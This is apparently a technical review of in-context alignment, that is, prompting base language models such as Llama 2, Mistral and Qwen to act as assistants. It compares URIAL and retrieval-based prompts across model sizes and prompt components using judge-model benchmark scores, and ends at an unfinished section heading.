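# Reliability of in-context alignment across base model sizes

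## What is in-context alignment, and how does the prompt work?

In-context alignment makes a base model behave like a chat assistant by placing text before the user's question, without changing the model's weights (the numbers set during training). A base model is a network trained only to predict the next token of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on sample instructions with good answers, and often also on people's preferences between competing answers. For example, Llama 2 Chat, which Meta built in 2023, is the fine-tuned counterpart of the base model Llama 2.

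A prompt costs far less than fine-tuning, and anyone can rewrite it in a few minutes. It also lets researchers see what a base model can do before its developer tunes it. It is harder to tell whether the same prompt works as well on a small model as on a large one, and whether it keeps working when its layout or the kind of question changes.

### A bare question

A base model treats a question on its own as the start of a document and continues it with whatever text usually follows such a start, which may not be an answer. Han (2023) pointed out in *In-Context Alignment* that web pages often list related questions together without answering any of them, so a model trained on those pages may well produce more questions.

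*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways that base models respond to a user's request: they repeat the question, invent extra questions, add context to the question, or answer it with little coherence or little useful information. Asked how to get a wine stain out of a shirt, a base model may repeat the question, go on to ask about coffee stains, or add that the shirt is white cotton and the wine was spilled at a party two days ago. All three could reasonably follow the question on a web page.

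Small additions to the prompt can change this. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 2 base model with 7 billion parameters, or weights (7B), produced repetitive, meaningless text when given a bare query. The same model gave a sensible answer when the query was wrapped in ChatML, a set of markers that developers commonly use in fine-tuning to show where each speaker's text begins and ends. Adding an opening instruction made the answer fuller. This was a single example, and software had to cut the output at an end marker because the model did not stop by itself.

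### Learning from the prompt

In-context alignment relies on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. The standard terms zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. In zero-shot use, the model gets only an instruction in ordinary language. One-shot use provides a single demonstration, and few-shot use provides as many as fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100.

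*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers one account of why a model trained only to predict text can do this. Documents are coherent over long stretches, so to predict the next word well, the model must infer what kind of document it is in. A prompt full of examples resembles a document with a hidden common theme, which the model infers and continues. The experiments used a small synthetic dataset, so the account is only suggestive for models trained on the web. But they also reproduced some weaknesses of real models. Results depended on the order of the examples, and in some cases giving no examples worked better than giving several.

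Most early work on in-context learning dealt with classification and multiple-choice questions, where the examples mainly have to convey the task and its labels. An assistant prompt has to show the model how to respond in general, including when to refuse and when to stop.

### From fourteen conversations to three examples

In 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested in-context alignment by prompting their models with 14 fictional conversations, 4,600 words in all (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*). Two of the researchers had written the prompt in an ad hoc way before the team built any evaluations. The models often avoided harmful behaviour even though none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The team attributed this to the "personality" that the prompt conveyed. The prompt's benefit grew with model size. The team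 still expected prompting to have serious limits as an approach to alignment, arguing that a prompted model may only imitate what assistants sound like and so imply that it can book a flight when it can't.

Two years later Han replaced the fixed conversations with examples chosen afresh for every question. The pool was 9,716 user requests from Open Assistant, a public collection, each paired with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For a new question the method runs as follows:

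1. A retriever, a small model that compares texts by meaning, finds the requests in the pool that are most similar to the question.
2. Software adds those requests and their answers to the prompt until they fill about 3,000 tokens, skipping any example longer than 500. On average 9.4 examples fit.
3. It arranges them so that the closest matches stand last, next to the user's question.
4. The base model writes on from there, until it produces an end-of-text token or begins a new question of its own.

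Han tested this on Llama 2 13B with 300 requests and five sampled answers to each. GPT-4 compared every answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older fine-tuned OpenAI model. The base model won 11.4% of the comparisons with no examples, 62.9% with examples drawn at random, and 78.4% with examples retrieved from the same pool for their relevance. Most of the gain therefore came from having examples at all, and a smaller part came from their relevance.

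Retrieval also has a weakness, because changing the prompt with every question can change how the assistant behaves. In one of Han's own cases, a test request asked the model to insult the user with swearing. Some of the sampled answers declined politely and others complied enthusiastically. Of the five most similar requests in the pool, the first two (one asked for a dirty joke) were paired with refusals and the other three with cooperative answers. Han conjectures that the mixed examples produced the mixed behaviour.

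### The parts of the URIAL prompt

In December 2023, Lin and colleagues published URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), which again used a fixed prompt, but a much shorter one. Huang and colleagues later divided the prompt into three parts, and this division is useful for the rest of this report.

The prompt format is the set of labels and symbols that separate questions from answers. URIAL uses Markdown, a simple notation for formatting plain text. One heading marks each query, another marks each answer, and a row of three backticks opens and closes the text under each heading. The system prompt is the opening instruction that describes the assistant. Lin and colleagues adapted theirs from the one Meta wrote for Llama 2 Chat. The examples are sample questions with answers, and they make up more than four-fifths of the prompt's length.

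Put briefly and in other words, the default prompt runs like this:

1. The instruction explains that a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant follows. The assistant is helpful, respectful and honest, gives detailed and well-organised answers in a lively tone, avoids anything harmful or false, and may turn down controversial topics.
2. Someone asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer sympathises, declines, suggests talking to a trusted person or going to the authorities, and closes with a reminder about the consequences of violence.
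3. Someone asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The answer greets the user, lists six numbered techniques, warns against coercion and offers more help.
4. Someone asks for common types of renewable energy. The answer again opens with a greeting, describes five sources in a numbered list, sums up and invites further questions.
5. The user's real question comes last, under the same heading as the sample queries. After it stands the heading for an answer, with the opening backticks and nothing behind them.

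The base model has to fill that gap. The three finished answers above it show what belongs there, and the backticks closing each one show how an answer ends.

The "restyled" in the name refers to the sample answers. Lin and colleagues found that plain examples, such as a list of energy sources, led to answers that people often disliked even when the facts were right. They rewrote the samples in the style of ChatGPT, with a friendly restatement of the question, numbered points that each give a topic and details, and a short summary. The full prompt is 1,011 tokens, or 671 words. A one-example version takes 543 tokens and an eight-example version takes 2,026. Because the text never changes, a computer can process it once and store the result, which isn't possible with Han's method.

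"URIAL" can refer to different prompts. In its code repository, AI2, the institute where much of the work took place, now recommends two later versions with three examples each, one without a refusal and one that it labels safer. It keeps the original prompts there as "previous versions". Huang and colleagues used the version labeled safer. The choice of version alone may explain small differences between published scores.

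### Why anyone expected three examples to be enough

URIAL builds on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed. It holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the long first stage of next-token prediction, and that alignment teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use with people. If so, alignment should need little training. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65B version of Meta's first LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Human raters judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. This result supports the hypothesis only indirectly, and the method still changes the model's weights.

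Lin and colleagues looked for something more direct. They asked how often a fine-tuned model chooses a token that its base model would not have chosen in the same place. The measurement takes a question *q* and lets the fine-tuned model answer it with greedy decoding, which means that the model always takes its most probable next token. The result is a sequence of tokens *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on. At each position *t*, the base model receives the question and all the answer tokens before that position, a context *x*ₜ, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The base rank of the token that the fine-tuned model actually chose is

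ηₜ = 1 + the number of tokens *v* for which P_base(*v* | *x*ₜ) > P_base(*o*ₜ | *x*ₜ).

Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the token has rank 1, meaning that the base model also gives it the highest probability. Positions where the token ranks second or third are marginal, and those where it ranks lower are shifted, because the base model would be unlikely to choose it.

Over 1,000 test requests, 77.7% of tokens had rank 1 and 92.2% were in the top three. Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of 7B models: Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, Llama 2 with Vicuna (another assistant built on it), and Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version. They give the share of shifted tokens as 5 to 7%, although the 92.2% figure leaves 7.8% and their conclusion gives a range of 5 to 8%. Most of the frequently shifted tokens related to style or caution, such as "However", "cannot", "Here" and "sorry".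 In an answer about the smallest breed of dog, "Chihuahua" was unshifted. Shifts were also concentrated near the beginning of answers, and the average base rank fell below 5 soon after the fifth token and stayed there.

This result is striking, but it is limited evidence of what a base model can do alone, because the fine-tuned model wrote all of the answers. When the base model predicted the fiftieth token, it already had 49 tokens of a good answer to continue, which next-token prediction should be able to do. Lin and colleagues had also placed the question in their Markdown template, so the base model had more than a bare question to work from. A base model working alone has to write the opening words itself. The two models differ most there, and an early mistake changes the context for everything that follows.

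Stopping raises a similar problem. The end of an answer is one position among perhaps two hundred, so a base model could fail to stop on every answer and the average would hardly change. The measurement therefore supports the claim that a base model can produce the content of good answers, but not that it would start an answer properly or finish it.

Researchers have since applied the same kind of measurement to models trained by reinforcement learning, where the model tries out answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) describes this as replaying the trained model's output under the base model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looks only at positions where the two models diverge strongly. Even there, more than 80% of the trained model's first choices were among the base model's top three under one training recipe, and more than 90% under another.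 *The Imitation Game* (2026) finds that, in training on reasoning and mathematics, reinforcement learning changes the base model's ranking much less than fine-tuning on sample answers does. The pattern therefore also appears in models other than Llama 2, but the measurement has the same limitation whichever model wrote the replayed text.

The superficial alignment hypothesis is still disputed. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that LIMA and URIAL show only that lightweight methods work up to a point. Part of the problem was that nobody had precisely defined "knowledge" or "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to define them in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They measure how much information must be added to a model to reach a given score on a task, using the length of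 the shortest program that reaches that score with access to the model's weights. A prompt is usually a very short program of this kind.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base models SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Among the shortest programs, prompts worked best, including URIAL-style ones that explain the task and add examples, but their gains were modest, and larger gains required training data or new parameters. Olmo 3 7B needed about five million bits to reach its best mathematics score. After its developers finished training it as an assistant, program size made little difference beyond ten thousand bits, perhaps partly because that training included GSM8K problems. This evidence suggests that the hypothesis is a matter of degree, since much of the ability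 is already in the base model and a short prompt draws out some of it.

### Reading the scores

Two tests recur in this literature, and both rely on a judge model, a language model that grades other models' answers. Lin and colleagues built one of them, just-eval-instruct, from existing collections, with 800 ordinary requests and 200 unsafe ones. GPT-4 graded the ordinary answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. ChatGPT graded the answers to unsafe requests for safety on the same scale. When people compared pairs of answers, they agreed with the judge 87.8% of the time.

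MT-Bench consists of 80 conversations with two user turns each, and the judge scores the answers from 1 to 10. It tests how a model handles a follow-up, which URIAL's three single-turn examples do not demonstrate. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong judge models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Judge models also have weaknesses, and scores from different judges are not directly comparable.

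Lin and colleagues' scores for Llama 2 7B show why the overall average needs to be broken down. The last column here is the average without safety.

| Prompt | All six qualities | Safety | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 2.90 | 1.57 | 3.16 |
| Three plain examples | 3.18 | 1.97 | 3.42 |
| Three retrieved examples | 3.72 | 2.17 | 4.03 |
| URIAL, three styled examples | 4.33 | 4.29 | 4.34 |

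URIAL leads retrieval by 0.61 points overall, and more than half of that lead comes from safety. On the other five qualities, the lead is about 0.3 points. This is unsurprising because one of URIAL's three examples is a refusal and its system prompt includes instructions to be cautious. The choice of test also matters. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that URIAL fell short of instruction fine-tuning on MT-Bench, especially with more capable base models.

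### What counts as reliable

In this report, a prompt is reliable to the extent that it keeps producing usable answers when the base model's size, the configuration, the decoding settings or the type of task changes. The configuration is the particular combination of format, system prompt and examples. Decoding settings are the rules for picking each next token, such as how much randomness to allow.

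A model can have a high average score and still be unreliable. URIAL's overall score in the table is 4.33. A model could get that average by scoring 4.33 on each of ten answers, or by scoring 4.7 on nine and 1 on a tenth that was empty, and a user would easily notice the difference.

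## Do larger base models respond better?

In 2021, Askell and colleagues ran experiments that are still among the cleanest tests of model size. They trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on the same 400 billion tokens, so differences between the models come from their size, not their data.

The team wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and checked which answer each model favoured. Larger models did somewhat better even with no prompt. With the prompt of 14 conversations, scores were higher and rose faster with size.

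TruthfulQA is a tougher test of that trend because its designers chose questions on which larger models would do worse. For this test, the team used context distillation instead of the prompt itself, fine-tuning the model to predict text as if the prompt came before it. This seemed to reverse the pattern, with the largest models more accurate than the smaller ones, although the improvement was slight. Context distillation changes the model's weights, but on many other tests it worked about as well as the prompt.

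Toxic language followed a similar pattern. Larger models wrote more toxic continuations of a given text without the prompt, but toxicity appeared to fall as models grew when the prompt was included. When the given text was itself toxic, the prompt helped large models more than small ones.

Small models sometimes did worse with the prompt than without it. In two Python programming tests, all on models with extra training on code, the prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the 13B and 52B models. Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confuses small models.

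They also had contractors chat with pairs of prompted models and pick the better response, about 6,000 times. From 197 million to 13 billion parameters, the ratings rose by about the same amount each time model size grew by the same factor. Between 13B and 52B, they hardly moved. The team did not believe that the two models were equally capable and attributed the plateau to the contractors, who had little instruction and an incentive to finish quickly. Ratings that level off among the largest models may only mean that the judge, whoever it is, can no longer tell the models apart.

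### Llama 2 at three sizes

Huang and colleagues tested the three Llama 2 base models on 200 requests from just-eval-instruct, half ordinary and half unsafe. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 on all six qualities, and the scores are averages of those ratings.

| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |
| Format | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Format and system prompt | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
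| Format, system prompt and examples (URIAL) | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |

The larger model scores higher in every row, and its lead grows as the prompt gets fuller. Going from 7B to 70B adds 0.21 points when the prompt contains only the question and 0.64 points when it contains all of URIAL. This agrees with the 2021 result that large models gain more from a prompt.

When Huang and colleagues kept the examples but left out the format, the system prompt or both, the scores of the three sizes still did not overlap. The worst 70B configuration scored 4.73 and the best 13B one 4.49, while the worst 13B configuration scored 4.43 and the best 7B one 4.34. The 0.24-point gap between 70B and 13B is comfortable, but the gap between 13B and 7B is only 0.09 points on 200 requests, and another sample of requests could easily reverse it. In a second experiment, with sample answers written by GPT-4, the 13B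 model's score fell as low as 4.30, so a 13B model with an unsuitable prompt can do worse than a 7B model with a good one. The 70B model did not always score highest either. With a system prompt but no format or examples, it scored 1.74, far below both smaller models, because most of its answers were empty.

Increasing model size mainly improved the content of the answers. With the full URIAL prompt, factuality rose from 3.86 at 7B to 4.79 at 70B, and helpfulness rose from 4.05 to 4.93. Safety was already 4.97 at 7B, which left almost no room for improvement, so the overall average slightly understates the effect of size. The average of the other five qualities rose from 4.04 to 4.79.

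The full prompt's scores also rose with size on four further tests, but two of those results need qualification. IF-Eval has 541 requests containing instructions that a program can check. The three models averaged 20.6%, 25.0% and 31.1% with URIAL, and 26.5%, 30.0% and 30.9% with the request alone. So the prompt made the two smaller models worse at following precise instructions and made little difference to the 70B model. This resembles the programming result from 2021.

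The other is Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, where the unprompted base model gained more from size (30.7 to 42.2) than the prompted one (27.5 to 34.3). Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment of any kind suppresses some of a model's knowledge. The result may be partly an artefact, because the output is scored on whether its first sentence contains the right answer, and URIAL's examples lead the model to begin with a greeting.

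### Comparing different families

AI2's code repository for URIAL lists MT-Bench scores for a wider range of base models from 2023 and early 2024. Zhao and colleagues later published a longer comparison that included Llama 3, a 4-bit version of Mixtral 8x22B, and GPT-4-Base (the untuned GPT-4), which OpenAI let them use. All of these models used URIAL.

| Base model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
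|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B (4-bit) | 8.28 | 7.14 | 7.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.11 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.69 | 6.19 | 6.94 |
| Mistral 7B (v0.1) | 7.49 | 5.86 | 6.67 |
| Yi 34B | 7.19 | 6.16 | 6.67 |
| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 | 5.04 | 6.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 6.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 6.13 |
| Gemma 7B | 6.97 | 5.04 | 6.00 |
| phi-2 (2.7B) | 7.04 | 4.66 | 5.85 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 4.65 | 5.75 |
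| Llama 2 13B | 6.27 | 4.41 | 5.34 |
| Yi 6B | 5.96 | 3.99 | 4.97 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 3.91 | 4.83 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.08 | 2.86 | 3.97 |
| OLMo 7B | 3.95 | 2.86 | 3.41 |

Within a family, larger models score higher. Llama 2 goes from 4.83 to 5.34 to 7.11, Gemma from 3.97 to 6.00, and Yi from 4.97 to 6.67.

Size predicts scores much less well across families. The four 7B models that AI2 tested range from 3.41 (OLMo) to 6.67 (Mistral), a spread of 3.26 points, while making Llama 2 ten times larger adds only 2.28. Mistral 7B beats Llama 2 13B by more than a point and equals Yi 34B, and phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, beats Llama 2 13B by half a point. Someone choosing a base model for in-context alignment in early 2024 would have done better to go by its developer than by its size.

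Llama 3 70B and GPT-4-Base have the most surprising results. They score 0.6 to 0.7 points lower than Llama 2 70B, although their fine-tuned counterparts do far better on MT-Bench than Llama 2 Chat 70B. The whole deficit comes from the second turn. On the first turn, GPT-4-Base scores 7.96 and Llama 3 70B 7.71, both ahead of Llama 2 70B's 7.61. On the follow-up question, their scores drop by 2.92 and 2.62 points, against 1.00 for Llama 2 70B. Zhao and colleagues suspect that URIAL's single-turn examples cause the drop. This seems partly right, since Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44 when they gave each example a second turn. But it doesn't explain why Llama 2 70B did so well on the second turn without such examples.

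These scores are reported to two decimals but are less precise than that, since MT-Bench has only 80 conversations. They also depend heavily on the set-up. When Huang and colleagues ran the same benchmark on Llama 2 with URIAL, they got 3.35, 3.74 and 5.34 for the three sizes. The order matches AI2's, but every score is lower by at least about 1.5 points, and their 70B model ties with AI2's 13B model. Scores from different groups therefore can't be pooled to plot quality against size.

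### Below two billion parameters

Most of the models discussed so far have at least 6 billion parameters. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) compared medium-sized models with much smaller ones from the same families on all 1,000 requests of just-eval-instruct. The "bare" column gives the base model's scores when the prompt contains only the request and a space for the answer. Each score is the average across the five qualities other than safety.

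| Model | Bare | URIAL | Fine-tuned counterpart | Gap between URIAL and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 1.50 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 0.02 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 0.32 |

The average score falls by 1.23 points from the medium models to the small ones with URIAL, and by 0.72 with fine-tuning. Both prompted small models score below the neutral 3. Ponce and Etchegoyhen conclude that fine-tuning is more robust at small sizes.

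That conclusion rests mostly on Llama, where the gap between prompt and fine-tuning doubles. The gap stays small for EuroLLM, but this seems to reflect poor fine-tuning of the 1.7B model rather than a good prompt. From the larger model to the 1.7B one, the prompted EuroLLM loses 1.31 points, more than the prompted Llama does, and the fine-tuned EuroLLM loses 1.01, against 0.42 for the fine-tuned Llama. Ponce and Etchegoyhen suggest that the fine-tuned EuroLLM loses more because Llama's developers also trained their model on preferences between answers and EuroLLM's did not.

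The 0.02 gap for EuroLLM 9B is also uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper gives the prompted model 4.09 instead of 4.27, which would make the gap 0.20. The appendix scores for the five qualities are the same as those for Spanish, so this is probably a copying mistake.

For reliability, the averages matter less than how often an answer is unusable. With URIAL, Llama 3.2 1B produced endless output on 13.4% of requests, compared with 1.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The rates for the smaller and larger EuroLLM models were 5.5% and 1.3%.

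In this table, URIAL adds an average of 1.00 point to the small models but only 0.44 to the medium ones, whereas in the 2021 experiments and in Llama 2, large models gained more from the prompt than small ones. The medium models have less to gain because they already score 3.62 without URIAL. In Huang and colleagues' tests on the same five qualities, Llama 2 7B scored about 2.8 and Llama 2 70B about 3.2 with only the Markdown format. The comparison is loose because the judges and requests differ, but base models of 8B or 9B seem to have become better at answering questions without being shown how.

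### What else changes along with size

Comparing models within a family isolates the effect of size if the models differ only in their number of parameters. The models Askell and colleagues compared met this condition, but models in commercial and open families often differ in other ways too.

Models in the same family can differ in training data as well as size. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba trained most sizes of Qwen2 on 7 trillion tokens but trained the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, on 12 trillion. The extra data presumably narrows the difference that size would otherwise make. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 18 trillion tokens for the next series, so Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 models of the same size are far from equivalent.

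The training procedure can also differ between model sizes. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), AI2 ended OLMo 2's pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage on selected high-quality text. AI2 ran this stage once for the 1B model, on 50 billion tokens. For the 7B, 13B and 32B models, it ran the stage several times with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting weights. If OLMo 2 7B responds better to a prompt than OLMo 2 1B, the averaging may be part of the reason.

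Compression mostly affects the largest models. To fit a 70B model on their hardware, Huang and colleagues used a method called GPTQ to store its weights in 4 bits each, and left the two smaller models uncompressed. Rounding weights this coarsely usually lowers quality a little, so it probably held the 70B scores down, and the true advantage of size in Llama 2 may be slightly larger than the table shows. A 4-bit model can still give good answers, since the highest-scoring prompted model in Zhao and colleagues' comparison was also stored in 4 bits. Huang and colleagues' results don't show whether the 70B model's occasional odd behaviour is due to its size or its compression.

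### Assistant text in pretraining

The most serious of these confounders is that developers now include instructions and answers in pretraining data. A model trained this way still counts as a base model because it has only been trained to predict the next token. But some of those tokens came from assistant conversations, so a prompt like URIAL elicits behaviour the model was already trained on.

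Alibaba deliberately included instruction data in pretraining to improve in-context learning and instruction following, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report*. AI2 did the same with its open models. The midtraining pool for OLMo 2 held 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a large collection of tasks rewritten as instructions with answers. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 100 billion tokens that its base models saw in midtraining included 5.0% FLAN, 1.1% from the dataset that AI2 had used to fine-tune an earlier assistant, Tulu 3, and at least another 6% step-by-step reasoning, much of it written by other models. The Tulu portion alone contains 1.45 million documents, compared with the 1,000 used for fine-tuning in LIMA, the study behind the superficial alignment hypothesis.

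Other developers publish less about their data, and the evidence about their models is more anecdotal. When Lin, the lead author of the URIAL paper, chatted with the base version of Llama 3 8B, its replies often named OpenAI as its developer. The most likely source is ChatGPT transcripts on the web. If so, a base model can learn assistant behavior even when its developer doesn't deliberately add instruction data, and models trained on more recent web pages will have learned more of it.

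*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions with no other text in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output tried to answer the question or just continued the text. All three Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time, including one with only 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3-Base, by far the largest model at 685 billion parameters, tried least often. Liu and colleagues call it a "nearly pure" base model. Llama 3.1 8B and the two DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was placed in a suitable template.

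So on this measure, larger models behave less like assistants, at least at the extremes of size. Size is unlikely to be the cause. Training data is a much more likely one, although Liu and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and had no access to the data.

They also found that a prompt can harm a model of this kind. The table gives the average accuracy of two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks.

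| Prompt | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's own chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Description of a conversation between a user and an assistant | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Both models do best with no prompt. With the prompt closest to a system prompt, in the last row, the larger model got almost nothing right. These are specialised mathematics models, so an ordinary base model answering ordinary requests would probably produce different numbers. Still, a fuller prompt helped every Llama 2 size in the first table above, and helped the larger ones more, while neither pattern holds here.

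Not every recent base model behaves like a chat model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3 1.7B Base produced gibberish when given the question in the chat format of its fine-tuned counterpart, so the comparison had to use a plain instruction to answer the following question. Any assistant text the model saw in pretraining had apparently not taught it to handle the special markers in that format.

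### What newer models show about size

Work from 2026 adds a few results on newer and larger base models, though none of it repeats the Llama 2 experiment.

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on abstract pattern puzzles, giving them three solved examples before each new one. For instance, the sequence AAABAAA continues with B. Larger models generally did better among the Llama models and the fine-tuned Qwen models. But the Qwen2.5 base model with 32 billion parameters got 74.5% right, while the 72B one got 54.0%. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, got 82.0%, ahead of the Llama 3.1 70B base model at 70.5%.

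This test measures in-context learning, not alignment. The model must answer in the next token, so the score doesn't depend on tone, safety or stopping at the right point. Still, in-context alignment depends on in-context learning, and a 20-point drop between two sizes of one family is hard to dismiss. Pinier and colleagues do not explain the drop, but it is at least a reason to test the model one intends to use rather than assume that the largest in the series will respond best.

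On some tasks, larger base models do no better than smaller ones if none of them produces the required format. *ContractBench* (2026) tests whether models respect constraints while using software tools, and each of its 33 tasks requires the model to issue commands in a set format. Ten base models, from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Qwen2.5 72B and including the more recent Qwen 3.5 and Ministral 3, all scored 0% because none of them produced valid commands. A demonstration of the format might have raised their scores. On a different test of tool use, the Llama 2 base models scored 28.0% at 7B, 45.5% at 13B and 46.9% at 70B when Huang and colleagues gave them the URIAL prompt.

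Updating the Llama 2 results properly would require a recent model family with base models at several sizes, all trained on the same known data. Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, but the Qwen2.5 models that Liu and colleagues tested answer questions without a prompt. *ContractBench* notes that in the newer Qwen 3.5 series, Alibaba has published base models only up to 9B and offers the 27B and 397B models only as fine-tuned versions.

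## Which parts of the prompt matter, and does that depend on size?

The Llama 2 scores in the previous section rise as more parts are added to the prompt, but they cover only four of the eight ways to combine a format, a system prompt and examples. Huang and colleagues tested all eight at each model size, with the same requests, judge and scale.

| Parts in the prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
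| Format, system prompt and examples | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |
| System prompt and examples | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.77 |
| Format and examples | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.79 |
| Examples only | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Format and system prompt | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| System prompt only | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 |
| Format only | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Question alone | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |

Every configuration with examples scores higher than every configuration without them, at any model size. The lowest score with examples is 4.19, from the 7B model, and the highest without them is 3.81, from the 70B model. On this test, adding three examples raises the score more than a tenfold increase in size does. When the prompt already has a format and a system prompt, adding the examples raises the score by 0.94 points at 7B, 0.91 at 13B and 1.02 at 70B, so the gain hardly depends on size.

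The examples mostly improve things that the system prompt has already asked for, such as detail and an engaging tone. With the instruction and the format but no examples, the 70B model scored 2.66 for depth and 3.23 for engagement. Adding the examples raised these scores to 4.33 and 4.94, and the average answer grew from 94 words to 175. Removing the instruction but keeping the examples left the scores almost unchanged, at 4.30 and 4.90. Base models seem to pick up tone and length much more from examples than from instructions.

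Once the examples are included, the system prompt changes the average by at most 0.11 points. Zhao and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on MT-Bench with every subset of URIAL's three examples, with and without the instruction, and similarly found that the instruction made no clear difference.

The instruction affects the balance between safety and helpfulness in the smaller Llama 2 models. Adding it to a prompt that contained only examples raised the 7B model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00 and lowered its helpfulness score from 4.36 to 4.25. The 13B model showed the same trade-off. The 70B model already scored 4.99 for safety without the instruction, and adding it did not reduce helpfulness.

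Without examples, the system prompt helps more than the format at 7B and 13B, but the format helps more at 70B. This reversal comes from a single configuration in which the 70B model left most of its answers empty, so it does not show that larger models make less use of instructions. When the format is also present, the system prompt adds 0.83 points at 70B, compared with 0.65 at 7B.

Removing the format also removes less than the table suggests. Except for the question alone, every configuration without it still has plain "Query:" and "Answer:" labels and lacks only the Markdown headings and backticks. The experiment therefore shows that base models don't need Markdown symbols when they have examples, but not that they could manage with nothing to separate a question from its answer.

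Among the four configurations with examples, the full prompt scores lowest at 7B and highest at 70B. This fits the 2021 finding that a long prompt lowered small models' scores on programming tests. But the whole gap at 7B is 0.15 points, and the scores for five of the six qualities come from only 100 ordinary requests. The result is a reason to try a shorter prompt on a small model, but it doesn't prove that a shorter prompt will work better.

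### Replacing the parts

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues kept all three parts but tested two versions of each. The format was either Markdown or a version of ChatML. The system prompt was either URIAL's or the one Meta wrote for Llama 2 Chat. The sample questions stayed the same, but their answers came from either URIAL or GPT-4. This again gave eight configurations for each model size.

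The first three rows below give the average over six qualities. The last two give the spread recomputed from the published scores, first without safety and then for depth alone.

| | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best configuration | 4.23 | 4.50 | 4.87 |
| Worst configuration | 3.76 | 4.30 | 4.80 |
| Spread | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Spread without safety | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Spread in depth | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

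Nearly all of the variation in scores comes from the sample answers. Changing only the format or only the system prompt changed scores by at most 0.08 points, while changing only the answers changed them by up to 0.47 points at 7B. The 7B and 13B models always did better with URIAL's answers than with GPT-4's, while the 70B model did better with GPT-4's in three of four comparisons.

Much of the drop in scores at the smaller sizes is in safety. With Markdown and URIAL's system prompt, switching to GPT-4's sample answers lowered the 7B model's safety score from 4.97 to 3.50, apparently in part because GPT-4's answer to the dangerous request doesn't refuse outright. The average score for the other five qualities fell by only 0.13.

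Because the best configuration at each size uses ChatML's markers, Huang and colleagues suggest that the markers may help by showing more clearly where text begins and ends. The evidence for this is weak, since the worst configurations at 7B and 70B also use them.

### Are larger models less sensitive to the prompt?

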